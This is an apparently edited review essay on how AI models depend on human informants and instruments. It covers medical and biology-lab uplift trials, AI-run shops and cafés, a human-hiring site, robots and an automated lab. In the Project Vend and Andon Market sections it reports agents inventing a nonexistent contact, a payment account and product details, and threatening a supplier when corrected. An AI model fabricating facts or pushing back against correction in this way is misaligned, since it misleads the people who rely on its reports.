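A model's ratings of words can become more human-like without a camera or a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) further trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words. They then tested it on other words using representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between words in the model's ratings with those in people's. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

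Some of what the model learned transferred between languages and from the senses to movement. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the match for movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35. Taste and smell improved least, probably because people rate most words near zero on these scales, which leaves little to learn from.

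When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers instead of ratings, however, it did no better than before on five of the 11 scales. This suggests that part of the large gain came from learning how people use a rating scale rather than more about the things being rated.

The ratings in this experiment came from thousands of people, and collecting such data is slow. *Odor Map by LLM Inference of Verbal Descriptions* (2026) describes an attempt to avoid this for smells by using GPT-4o-mini to generate the descriptions that a panel of people would normally give. Earlier research had found that language models can judge, to some degree, which odours are similar. But such a model reuses what people have already written about familiar smells. A gas sensor could record which vapours are present in a new smell, but at least some people would have to smell it before anyone could be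 sure how it smells to humans.

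## Randomized trials in which people act as a model's eyes and hands

In the tests above, models got each question complete and in writing. But someone who wakes up with a strange headache has to notice what matters, describe it to the model, and act on the reply. Two large randomized trials published in 2026 measured how well people do this. One gave members of the public a model to consult about medical problems, and the other gave beginners models to consult in a biology laboratory. In a randomized trial, people are randomly assigned to get the AI or not, so a difference between the groups too big to be luck is probably an effect of having it.

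### Ten medical cases and 1,298 members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine having a medical problem at home. Three doctors wrote ten cases, including gallstones and a bleed around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on what each patient should do. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. The cases deliberately included unnecessary details, such as what the patient was studying at university.

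Participants chose where to seek help, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list. Three groups each used a different model from 2024. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. Each group gave 600 answers.

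The researchers also gave the models the full written cases and asked them the same questions directly. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| | Model given the full case | Model in conversation with a user | User's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | Under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | Under 34.5% |

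People without a model had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than people with one. The groups did about equally well at choosing where to seek help, and most people in every group chose wrongly. Even with all the facts, the models alone chose correctly only 56.3% of the time on average.

### Where the right answers got lost

The three models' average success rate fell from 94.9% with the full case to about 69% in conversation, partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16, sometimes in response to a question from the model. One person given the gallstones case never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

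These users had every fact on the page in front of them, but they had trouble knowing which ones mattered, much as the builders of the TEA laser did not know that the length of a wire was worth mentioning.

The models made mistakes too. In two of the 30 conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line.

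Two participants given the brain bleed case sent GPT-4o very similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o correctly sent one to emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistent advice, but the missing detail may also have contributed to the difference.

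A model that gets no mention of a symptom cannot tell whether the patient does not have it or did not think to say so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of terrible headaches are bleeds, and that 90% of bleeds but only 10% of other headaches start suddenly. If patients always report a sudden start, then silence about it lowers the probability of a bleed to

0.01 × 0.1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.1%.

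If patients mention a sudden start only half the time, silence leaves the probability at about 0.6%, five times higher. An honest answer to a single question, "Did it come on suddenly?", raises the probability to about 8% if it is yes and lowers it to 0.1% if it is no.

Users also often left out good answers that the model had given them. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but in under 34.5% of users' final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have given about 34%, so users were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad.

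An instrument could sometimes supply information that users leave out, but it would not help them choose among a model's suggestions. That choice depends on how clearly the model explains the suggestions and how much the user already knows.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to act as a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people with the same cases and the same models. GPT-4o may have passed on the important symptoms because it could not fully set aside its medical knowledge. The simulated patients also did well on different cases than people did, so simulation was a poor substitute for testing with people.

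### Do models that ask questions do better?

Doctors ask questions because they do not expect patients to know what is relevant. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis a doctor made from the referral letter and the conversation matched the final diagnosis. Words can therefore provide most of the information needed for a diagnosis when the person asking knows what to ask.

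Hua and colleagues tested whether everyday models from July 2026 do this. They wrote four cases that open with a vague, harmless-sounding message. In one, a patient who is vomiting suspects food poisoning, but later turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped their insulin, which can be life-threatening. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask first reduced this to 0 of 12.

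However, the instruction did not make the models ask the right questions. Only one of the three models asked about long-term illnesses or regular medicines in response to the first message about vomiting, compared with none without the instruction. The test is tiny, with one run per case and model and no real patients, but it suggests that it is easy to stop models from answering at once and harder to get them to find the decisive fact.

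*MedRoundsQA* (2026) compared AI models with resident physicians, who are doctors still in specialist training. Both questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 turns for each. The residents diagnosed 48% correctly and the models 27% on average. Because the patient was the same, the difference came from what they asked and how they interpreted the answers. How the patient described the illness also mattered. In one example with identical medical facts, a patient who gave the most revealing details first led the model to the correct diagnosis of heart failure, while a vague patient led it to ask generic questions and give a wrong or incomplete answer.

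The best results come from a system built to lead the conversation. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted by text with Google's AMIE in the days before an urgent appointment. AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information, and uses both to choose its next question. Before giving an assessment, it summarises the patient's account and invites the patient to correct it.

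Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among the top three in 75%. Nobody tested what AMIE's patients concluded for themselves, so these figures are most fairly compared with the 66% to 73% of conversations in Bean and colleagues' trial in which a model mentioned a relevant condition, not with the users' final answers.

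Even that comparison is rough. Brodeur and colleagues had no control group, clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and each patient had a single main complaint. AMIE's patients also had real symptoms, so they could answer unexpected questions by checking how they felt, whereas Bean and colleagues' participants had only a written scenario to consult. Newer systems that question the patient probably do better, but confirming this would require repeating the 2024 trial with them.

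### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

A person working in a laboratory has to carry out the work as well as report on it, while a patient mostly has to report. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run by Active Site, a research nonprofit. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They worked on five tasks with low-risk materials, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. All of them could use the internet, including YouTube, and half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Nobody taught them the work, and their instructions gave little more than the goals.

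The main measure was how many people succeeded at all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
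| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

In the bottom row, four of 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with five of 76 without. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, so this result is almost no evidence for or against a small effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At rates as low as those observed, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds only about 36% of the time.

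The AI group tended to do better on other measures. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days sooner. An analysis that pooled all five tasks produced a best estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. AI therefore probably helped a little, and a very large effect is unlikely.

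Of the beginners who worked without AI, 55% succeeded in growing cells, even though they had no mentor either. Experts had expected the task to be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge that people usually learn from a mentor, such as how to avoid contamination and how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. The beginners could try as often as they liked, and a machine counted the cells in whatever they submitted, so they could learn from their failures. For this task, at least, videos and practice were often an adequate replacement for a teacher.

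### Why the models helped so little

Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations convey this kind of work better than text conversations. In the AI group, 40% of people never uploaded a picture for a model to look at. But people who uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so the models' inability to see may not explain why they failed.

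The DNA task was difficult partly because it required working with symbols. The models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI requested materials sooner than those without it, but were no quicker to request the right ones. More capable models might avoid these errors, which better perception would not have prevented.

Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning had nearly twice the odds of growing cells successfully. The researchers found no clear link between success and how much people used the models. Beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, so using the model more does not necessarily help them.

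*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and sound. It kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. This was a reasonable guess from general knowledge of laboratory machines, but the model lacked local knowledge of which buttons these machines had. The camera did not solve the problem, as volunteers found it hard to position so that it showed their work, and mostly relied on text.

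For the pilot, the researchers switched to a text-based model, OpenAI's o1, which seemed to stop the invented buttons. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day task, five with the model and five with only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed the task. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. A final chemical test confirmed the intended product for three people with the model and two without it. The groups were too small to establish an effect. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot does not show what either group could have done alone.

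### What forecasters expected

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | With AI | Without AI |
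|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate, even for beginners without AI. This may be because experts forget how much they once had to learn, as one would expect if much of their knowledge is tacit. But only 17 virologists took part, and they may have misjudged other things, such as how much anyone can do in eight weeks.

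After learning the results, the forecasters expected only slow improvement. Their median prediction for people with AI was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Those predictions may be too low, since forecasters have underestimated how quickly models improve on written tests.

### The same generation of models on a screen

Beginners gained much more from AI when the whole task was on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments difficult questions and computer-based problems, with or without AI. Access to models roughly quadrupled the odds of a correct answer, raising accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken, beginners with AI scored higher than experts who had only the internet. However,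 the experts had at most half an hour per question, while the beginners had ample time.

The models came from the same generation as those in the laboratory trial, so the contrast can't be due to more capable models. On a screen, a beginner can copy the question to the model and copy the answer back, whereas in the laboratory the beginner has to notice what has gone wrong, describe it, and carry out the advice by hand.

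Even in tests done on a screen, people using AI models often scored lower than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, beginners with AI scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, was one exception. People with AI scored 28% on it, and the best model alone scored 21%, so a person can add something even when the model already has the whole question.

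Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial, writes in a post for METR that such trials measure the combined effect of a model's ability and the participants' ability to use it, so they may underestimate what people will achieve with more practice or better tools. He says nobody yet knows whether these trials underestimate or overestimate real-world effects. They also go out of date quickly. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and he proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers less of an obstacle than finding people able to run one.

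### Expert and untrained informants

Bean and colleagues report that the models scored 94.9% "alone", meaning without the participants. Three doctors had already decided which symptoms the patient had, which details to include and how to word them. The models therefore depended on a human account in both conditions, from experts in one and untrained people in the other, and the quality of the account made a large difference. The written biology tests are similar, because the experts who wrote the questions had already picked out the relevant facts.

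AMIE's results suggest that a model can make up for some of what an untrained informant lacks by asking better questions. A person can also learn to be a better informant, though four hours of training in how to use AI models did not make the laboratory beginners good informants.

Neither trial compared a human informant with an instrument, but instruments could replace the person far more fully in the laboratory trial than in the medical one. Only the patient can feel where a pain is or whether it came on suddenly, so a model has to get this from the patient, in words or by some other sign. In the laboratory trial, the researchers judged every task with machines that counted cells, read DNA sequences or measured concentrations. A model connected to those machines would not need a beginner to describe the results, and in an automated laboratory it would not need a beginner to do the physical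 work either.

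## AI agents that run shops and hire people

In the medical and laboratory trials, people consulted a model and then decided what to do. Companies have also put models in charge of physical businesses and had them instruct people. These models are *agents*, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as email, a web browser or a bank card. A shopkeeper needs a lot of what Hayek called local knowledge, such as what is left on the shelves and whether an employee has turned up. An agent without a body has to get this knowledge from staff, customers, records or cameras.

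### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In 2025, Anthropic ran Project Vend with the AI testing company Andon Labs. The project's shop began as a refrigerator in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, a messaging service. Under its instructions, it could have Andon Labs staff restock or inspect the shop for an hourly fee, and could ask them questions for free.

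Claudius could therefore get human reports at no cost, and the shop still lost money. Anthropic traces the steepest fall in the shop's value to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius sold for less than it had paid. It had quoted prices for them without researching them. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind, although six cans cost $15 online. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

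Some customers supplied useful facts without being asked. One pointed out that Claudius was charging $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had it for free, but Claudius carried on as before. Another questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic employees, since they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. More human observers would not have helped in either case, because Claudius already had the relevant fact.

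Claudius could also reject a correct report. On 31 March 2025, it invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee there told it that Sarah did not exist, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on, and that Claudius expanded to New York and London. Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Its inventory system always showed what it had paid for each item, and it could compare suppliers in a web browser. Anthropic also required it to check the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product, and considers this one of the most effective changes.

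A second agent, added as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but it approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused, and refunds tripled.

The main improvements gave Claudius better records and made it consult them, without adding human observers. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and its employees were getting tired of haggling, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

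Anthropic says that the agents "still needed a great deal of human support". People delivered the goods, stacked the shelves, approved purchases and got the agents out of trouble with customers. One employee claimed, with no evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius believed this and, in the confusion that followed, announced that a staff member called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. It could have counted the votes itself with its tool for making online forms. Customers who want free goods have a reason to mislead an agent, unlike the people who gave the model incomplete reports in the medical trial. Lying in a chat is also much easier than faking an entry in a sales record.

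### A boutique and a café

Andon Labs later set up larger businesses. In *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Stan (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. The company told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, picked the stock, set the opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. Its human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

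Luna watches the shop through security cameras, so it does have sensors. Moneywise reports that Luna saw an employee using a smartphone during a slow period and updated the staff handbook.

Mona, an AI agent that runs on Google's Gemini, started work at Andon Labs' café in Stockholm on 18 April (Business Today, 2026). *The barista is human* (Brooks, 2026) describes baristas brewing the coffee and serving the orders while Mona manages the business. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, the agent set up contracts for electricity and internet, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and opened accounts with wholesalers. An agent can do these tasks without a body because they consist of forms, contracts and messages.

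In August, The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reported that both businesses were struggling to make a profit. In September, Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* gave figures for the shop's first four months or so, based on a report in the German magazine Spiegel. Just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 was left. The shop had sold 800 products for about $25,000, less than the roughly $26,000 it had cost to run the AI.

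These numbers are incomplete. If the balance fell by $38,000 while $25,000 came in, about $63,000 went out. The Hustle reports that rent is $7,500 a month, or $30,000 over four months. Rent and computing would come to $56,000, leaving only $7,000 for stock, the mural and the wages of two or three people. Andon Labs probably pays some of these bills separately, which would make the true loss larger.

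The loss also doesn't show that Luna did worse than a person would have. Nobody gave a human manager the same money and a similar shop nearby, and new shops often lose money at first. But Luna's computing costs about $6,500 a month, so it isn't obviously cheaper than a human manager.

Most of the information about both businesses comes from Andon Labs, which has an interest in how they look. *Andon Labs*, the company's profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, advertises "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop". Barmann (2026) writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the shop has no clear purpose except as a marketing tool. The reports could be too favourable, but they may instead exaggerate how often the agents fail, because a ridiculous mistake brings the company at least as much attention as a profitable week.

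### Gloves, eggs and tomatoes

Some of the agents' mistakes come from not being able to see. When Mona applied to the Swedish police for permission to put seats outside the café, it included a made-up sketch of a street it had never seen, according to Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*. A barista could have photographed the street in a minute, but Mona did not ask anyone to.

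Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of how the AI agent Mona ordered 120 eggs in the first week, although the café has no stove. When the staff explained this, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Someone had to tell Mona about the missing stove, but a language model could have learned from its training what happens to a whole egg in a very fast oven.

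Other mistakes look more like forgetting. Daily Sabah lists orders for 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. Andon Labs blames Mona's repeat orders on its limited memory. A model can take in only a certain amount of text at once, called its context window, and an agent that runs for weeks produces far more than that. Once an order for gloves has dropped out of the window, the agent may order gloves again unless it looks up the earlier one. A barista could tell it there are plenty of gloves, but that message would eventually drop out too. A better solution would be a stock record that the agent must check before buying anything, much like the procedures Anthropic imposed on Claudius.

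According to Willison, fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. Mona had correct information but chose a bad solution. In Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a barista complains that he cannot use the tomatoes in anything on the menu, even though Mona chose the dishes itself. He displays the tomatoes, along with 10 litres of cooking oil, on what he calls a "wall of shame".

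Luna has made mistakes of this kind as well. In a phone interview with NBC, it explained why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, though the shop did not sell tea. Moneywise reports that Luna emailed within minutes to admit the error: "I don't know why I said that." It also planned to have no price tags, so that customers would have to phone it to ask for prices.

| What happened | Likely main cause | What might have prevented it |
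|---|---|---|
| Mona drew a street it had never seen | Could not observe it, and did not ask | A photograph |
| Mona ordered eggs for a café with no stove | Could not observe the kitchen | A list of equipment |
| Mona repeated orders | Forgot earlier ones | A stock record it had to check |
| Luna did not apply its own attendance policy | Forgot it | A rule to consult the handbook |
| Claudius sold metal cubes at a loss | Poor judgement | Checking costs before quoting a price |
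| Claudius charged for a drink that was free nearby | Poor judgement, after a customer told it | Acting on what it knew |
| Mona bought canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches | Poor judgement | Smaller orders of fresh tomatoes |
| Luna described tea it did not stock | Invented a detail | Checking the stock list |

The causes in the table are inferred from published accounts, and some incidents have more than one. The high-speed oven, for example, could also be classed as poor judgement. The proportions mean little, because the table includes only incidents that people found worth retelling. A newspaper probably wouldn't report that an agent ran out of milk because nobody told it the carton was empty. Still, an agent that could see everything in these businesses would have avoided only some of the mistakes. Luna, which has cameras, made several of the mistakes that seeing more would not have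 prevented.

Luna has done badly at some tasks that don't require sight. An employee told Spiegel that Luna had still not obtained permits for the shop's awning and sign, and that a human manager would have done so long ago. Mona got its permits in Stockholm, so an agent can do such paperwork, though the two cities' rules may differ a great deal.

### A worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts

In August 2026, Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to Stan, and Barmann adds that the shop sometimes stayed closed for hours as a result. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs eventually told it to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissing the worker, and people at Andon Labs reviewed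 the decision and carried it out. Headlines nonetheless presented this as an AI system firing a person on its own initiative.

Accounts differ on how much the company influenced the result. LobsterBlog, a newsletter relaying a report in TIME, says Luna first recommended a formal warning and suggested dismissal only after a manager asked a leading question. It also says Luna had answered "no worries" all 27 times workers were late, whereas Stan writes that Luna had issued warnings and arranged extra training. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes Andon Labs admitting that Luna "needed a nudge from us".

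Luna knew about the worker's lateness, since it had responded to it. It delayed partly because it had forgotten the policy, but the rest of the delay looks like reluctance to act. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. Luna then moved too quickly. Barmann reports that it recommended a replacement who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview. Luna already knew about the missed interview.

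Luna's absence from the shop caused some trouble. It approved an employee's trip to buy snacks with the company card, then withdrew permission, but the employee went anyway. Another time, it told the employee to "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the shop. Luna understood the situation both times but could only send messages. A human manager working from home would have had the same difficulty. Another employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity".

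Staff have also corrected Luna without being asked. When Luna instructed them to run the shop without price tags, they labelled the goods anyway, according to Schäfer, though Luna continued to set the prices. This correction became public because a journalist wrote about it, but employees probably fix many smaller things that nobody records, so the shop's results reflect the work of both Luna and its staff.

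According to Fortune (2026), Petersson says the businesses have no human "decision-makers", which is hard to reconcile with the price tags. Someone online asked for logs separating human decisions from Luna's. Luna replied in *On Running a Real Business*, on Andon Market's website, that it made dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and that it asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. A complete log would be much better evidence, especially if it included what the staff did on their own.

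### Paying strangers to look

Luna and Mona have regular staff, but an agent might need someone in a place only once. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website for hiring such people, in February 2026. Workers list their location, skills and hourly rate, and agents can search for, book and pay them. The jobs include delivering items, taking photos and acting as "sensory proxies to verify real-world conditions", according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. One of the first posts, quoted by Futurism, offered $10 for a video of the worker's hand.

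Far more people signed up to work for agents than the available tasks required. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) collected all 303 tasks visible on the site on 20 February, when the platform reported 539,000 registered workers, or almost 1,800 per task. Some tasks, such as requests to follow a social media account, had room for hundreds of workers. Counting every available place, there were about 45 workers per place, but requesters had filled fewer than 3% of the places.

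Only 99 of the 303 tasks (32.7%) arrived through the interfaces meant for programs, and the rest came through the ordinary website. The share fell to 24.3% after the first week. It is a rough measure of how many tasks came from AI agents, because both people and agents can use either route. Futurism reports that people looking for work soon filled the task board with their own adverts, so some of the 303 entries may not have been tasks.

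More than 90% of the tasks allowed people to work remotely. Few of the early tasks therefore required someone to go to a particular place and look at something, which is what an agent without a body would seem to need most.

Workers who tried the site earned little. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter looked for work there and "didn't make a single cent". Either Mehta or Deshkumar also tried a task, following an Instagram page as instructed and sending a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. These are two people's experiences in the site's first weeks, though they fit the low number of filled places.

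The company's own figures also suggest that it did little business. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* mentions 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user per month. Sign-ups later passed 776,000, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), but this figure also comes from the platform, and it measures how many people want such work, not how much work agents have for them.

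The low demand may not last. In February 2026, few agents had money to spend or permission to spend it, and agents have become much more capable since. But an agent that hires a stranger also has to check that the stranger really looked, and the obvious proof is a photograph. If the agent needs to check something every day, such as whether a shelf is empty, a fixed camera would soon be cheaper than paying someone the site's median price of $25 for each visit. Hiring a person makes more sense for a single look at a place without a camera.

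## Replacing human observers with instruments and robots

A fixed camera can replace a person looking at a shelf, but someone or something has to connect it to the AI system, and the system has to interpret the pictures. Luna's shop came with working security cameras. Anthropic has used a robot dog to test whether Claude can set up such a connection itself.

### A robot dog and a beach ball

Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes a one-day experiment in August 2025 in which eight Anthropic researchers with little or no robotics experience tried to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. The organisers split them randomly into two teams of four and let only one team use Claude. Each team first steered its robot with the manufacturer's controller. The teams then had to connect their own computers to the robot's camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and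 write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to get the robot to find and fetch the ball without anyone steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot. Some of the online information about how to connect was wrong. The team without Claude believed it, gave up on the easiest method and eventually got a hint from the organisers. Once connected, the team without Claude wrote its steering program faster, but the program was harder to use.

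Some of the other team's mistakes concerned the room. The team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when its opponents' table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. It also trained a program to recognise its green ball, but the program had trouble recognising the ball on green artificial grass.

In the project's second phase, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the programming tasks to Claude Opus 4.7 alone.

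| | People without Claude | People with Claude | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Time for all five tasks compared | Did not finish | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code written | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, and approved the model's commands and its moves from one task to the next. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic's best model could not even connect to the robot by itself.

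Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but had little control over where the ball went. People steering by hand had managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball drift and adjust the next push. A researcher with more robotics experience also wrote a program that fetched the ball, so the task can be automated. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely do the same with more time and better supporting software.

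They see a pattern they have also observed in cybersecurity, in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models do most of the work alone. Connecting to the sensors and detecting the ball fit this pattern, since people did both faster with Claude in 2025 and Claude did both by itself in 2026. But no trial measured how much a person's help improved the model's results, so the trials provide no evidence about the middle stage. The tasks that Claude took over also consist mostly of reading documentation and writing code, which models were getting better at anyway. So the pattern may hold for the parts of physical work that resemble programming and take much longer to appear in the rest.

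### Mistaking a wall for a doorway

Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested models on the physical part more directly in *Claude plays robotics*. Models controlled a robot arm in a simulated kitchen to do tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. When they chose each movement of the gripper, the best model completed 5.5% of the tasks and several completed none. They did far better when they supervised a specialised network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. On familiar tasks, though, the network did better alone, because the models overrode its good suggestions.

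Speed is another obstacle. Keeping a legged robot balanced takes about 83 commands per second, while a language model produces one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation between commands so the models had time to respond.

They also replaced the camera images with another model's written descriptions. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, but newer ones did slightly worse, which suggests that newer models use details in the images that the descriptions leave out. For those models, a camera may already be a better source than a human observer, although the descriptions in this test came from a model, not a person.

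Simple readings helped more than extra images, most of which made little difference. A compass improved every model's navigation. A pointer that reported the object it was aimed at and the distance to it raised one model's success rate with the robot arm from 6% to 32%.

One model controlling a real robot dog saw its target reflected in a glass door and headed for the door. No model managed to steer the dog through a full lap of the office corridors. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* reports a similar failure with a drone meant to find and follow a person in an office. Andon Labs divided the job into five parts and compared models with programs that its staff had written with AI help. In its best runs, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat those programs on four parts. It could estimate the camera's tilt from the lines between floor tiles. But it could not build an accurate map of the office from video,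 and it flew the drone at a wall it mistook for a doorway.

Anyone who worked in that office could have told the model where the door was. A system given a recording of a scene may still have to infer the fact it needs. A temperature reading requires much less inference than a video.

### A laboratory run by GPT-5

A laboratory is an easier place for AI systems to work than an office, because people have already designed its machines to measure what matters. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with an automated laboratory in Boston. The two companies wanted to reduce the cost of making proteins without living cells. This method combines the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients, and the best proportions are hard to predict.

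Each round went like this:

1. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells and decided what to put in them.
2. Software checked that the laboratory could carry out the design.
3. Machines dispensed the liquids, kept the plates warm and measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so the brightness shows how much of it there is.
4. GPT-5 received the results and used them to design the next plates.

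The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six months. The best one made protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and yielded 27% more protein per litre.

The mixture used for the previous record cost $1,676 per litre and yielded 2.4 grams, or about $698 per gram. At the new yield of 3.04 grams, the same mixture would have cost about $551 per gram, so roughly half of the saving came from the higher yield and the rest from a cheaper mixture.

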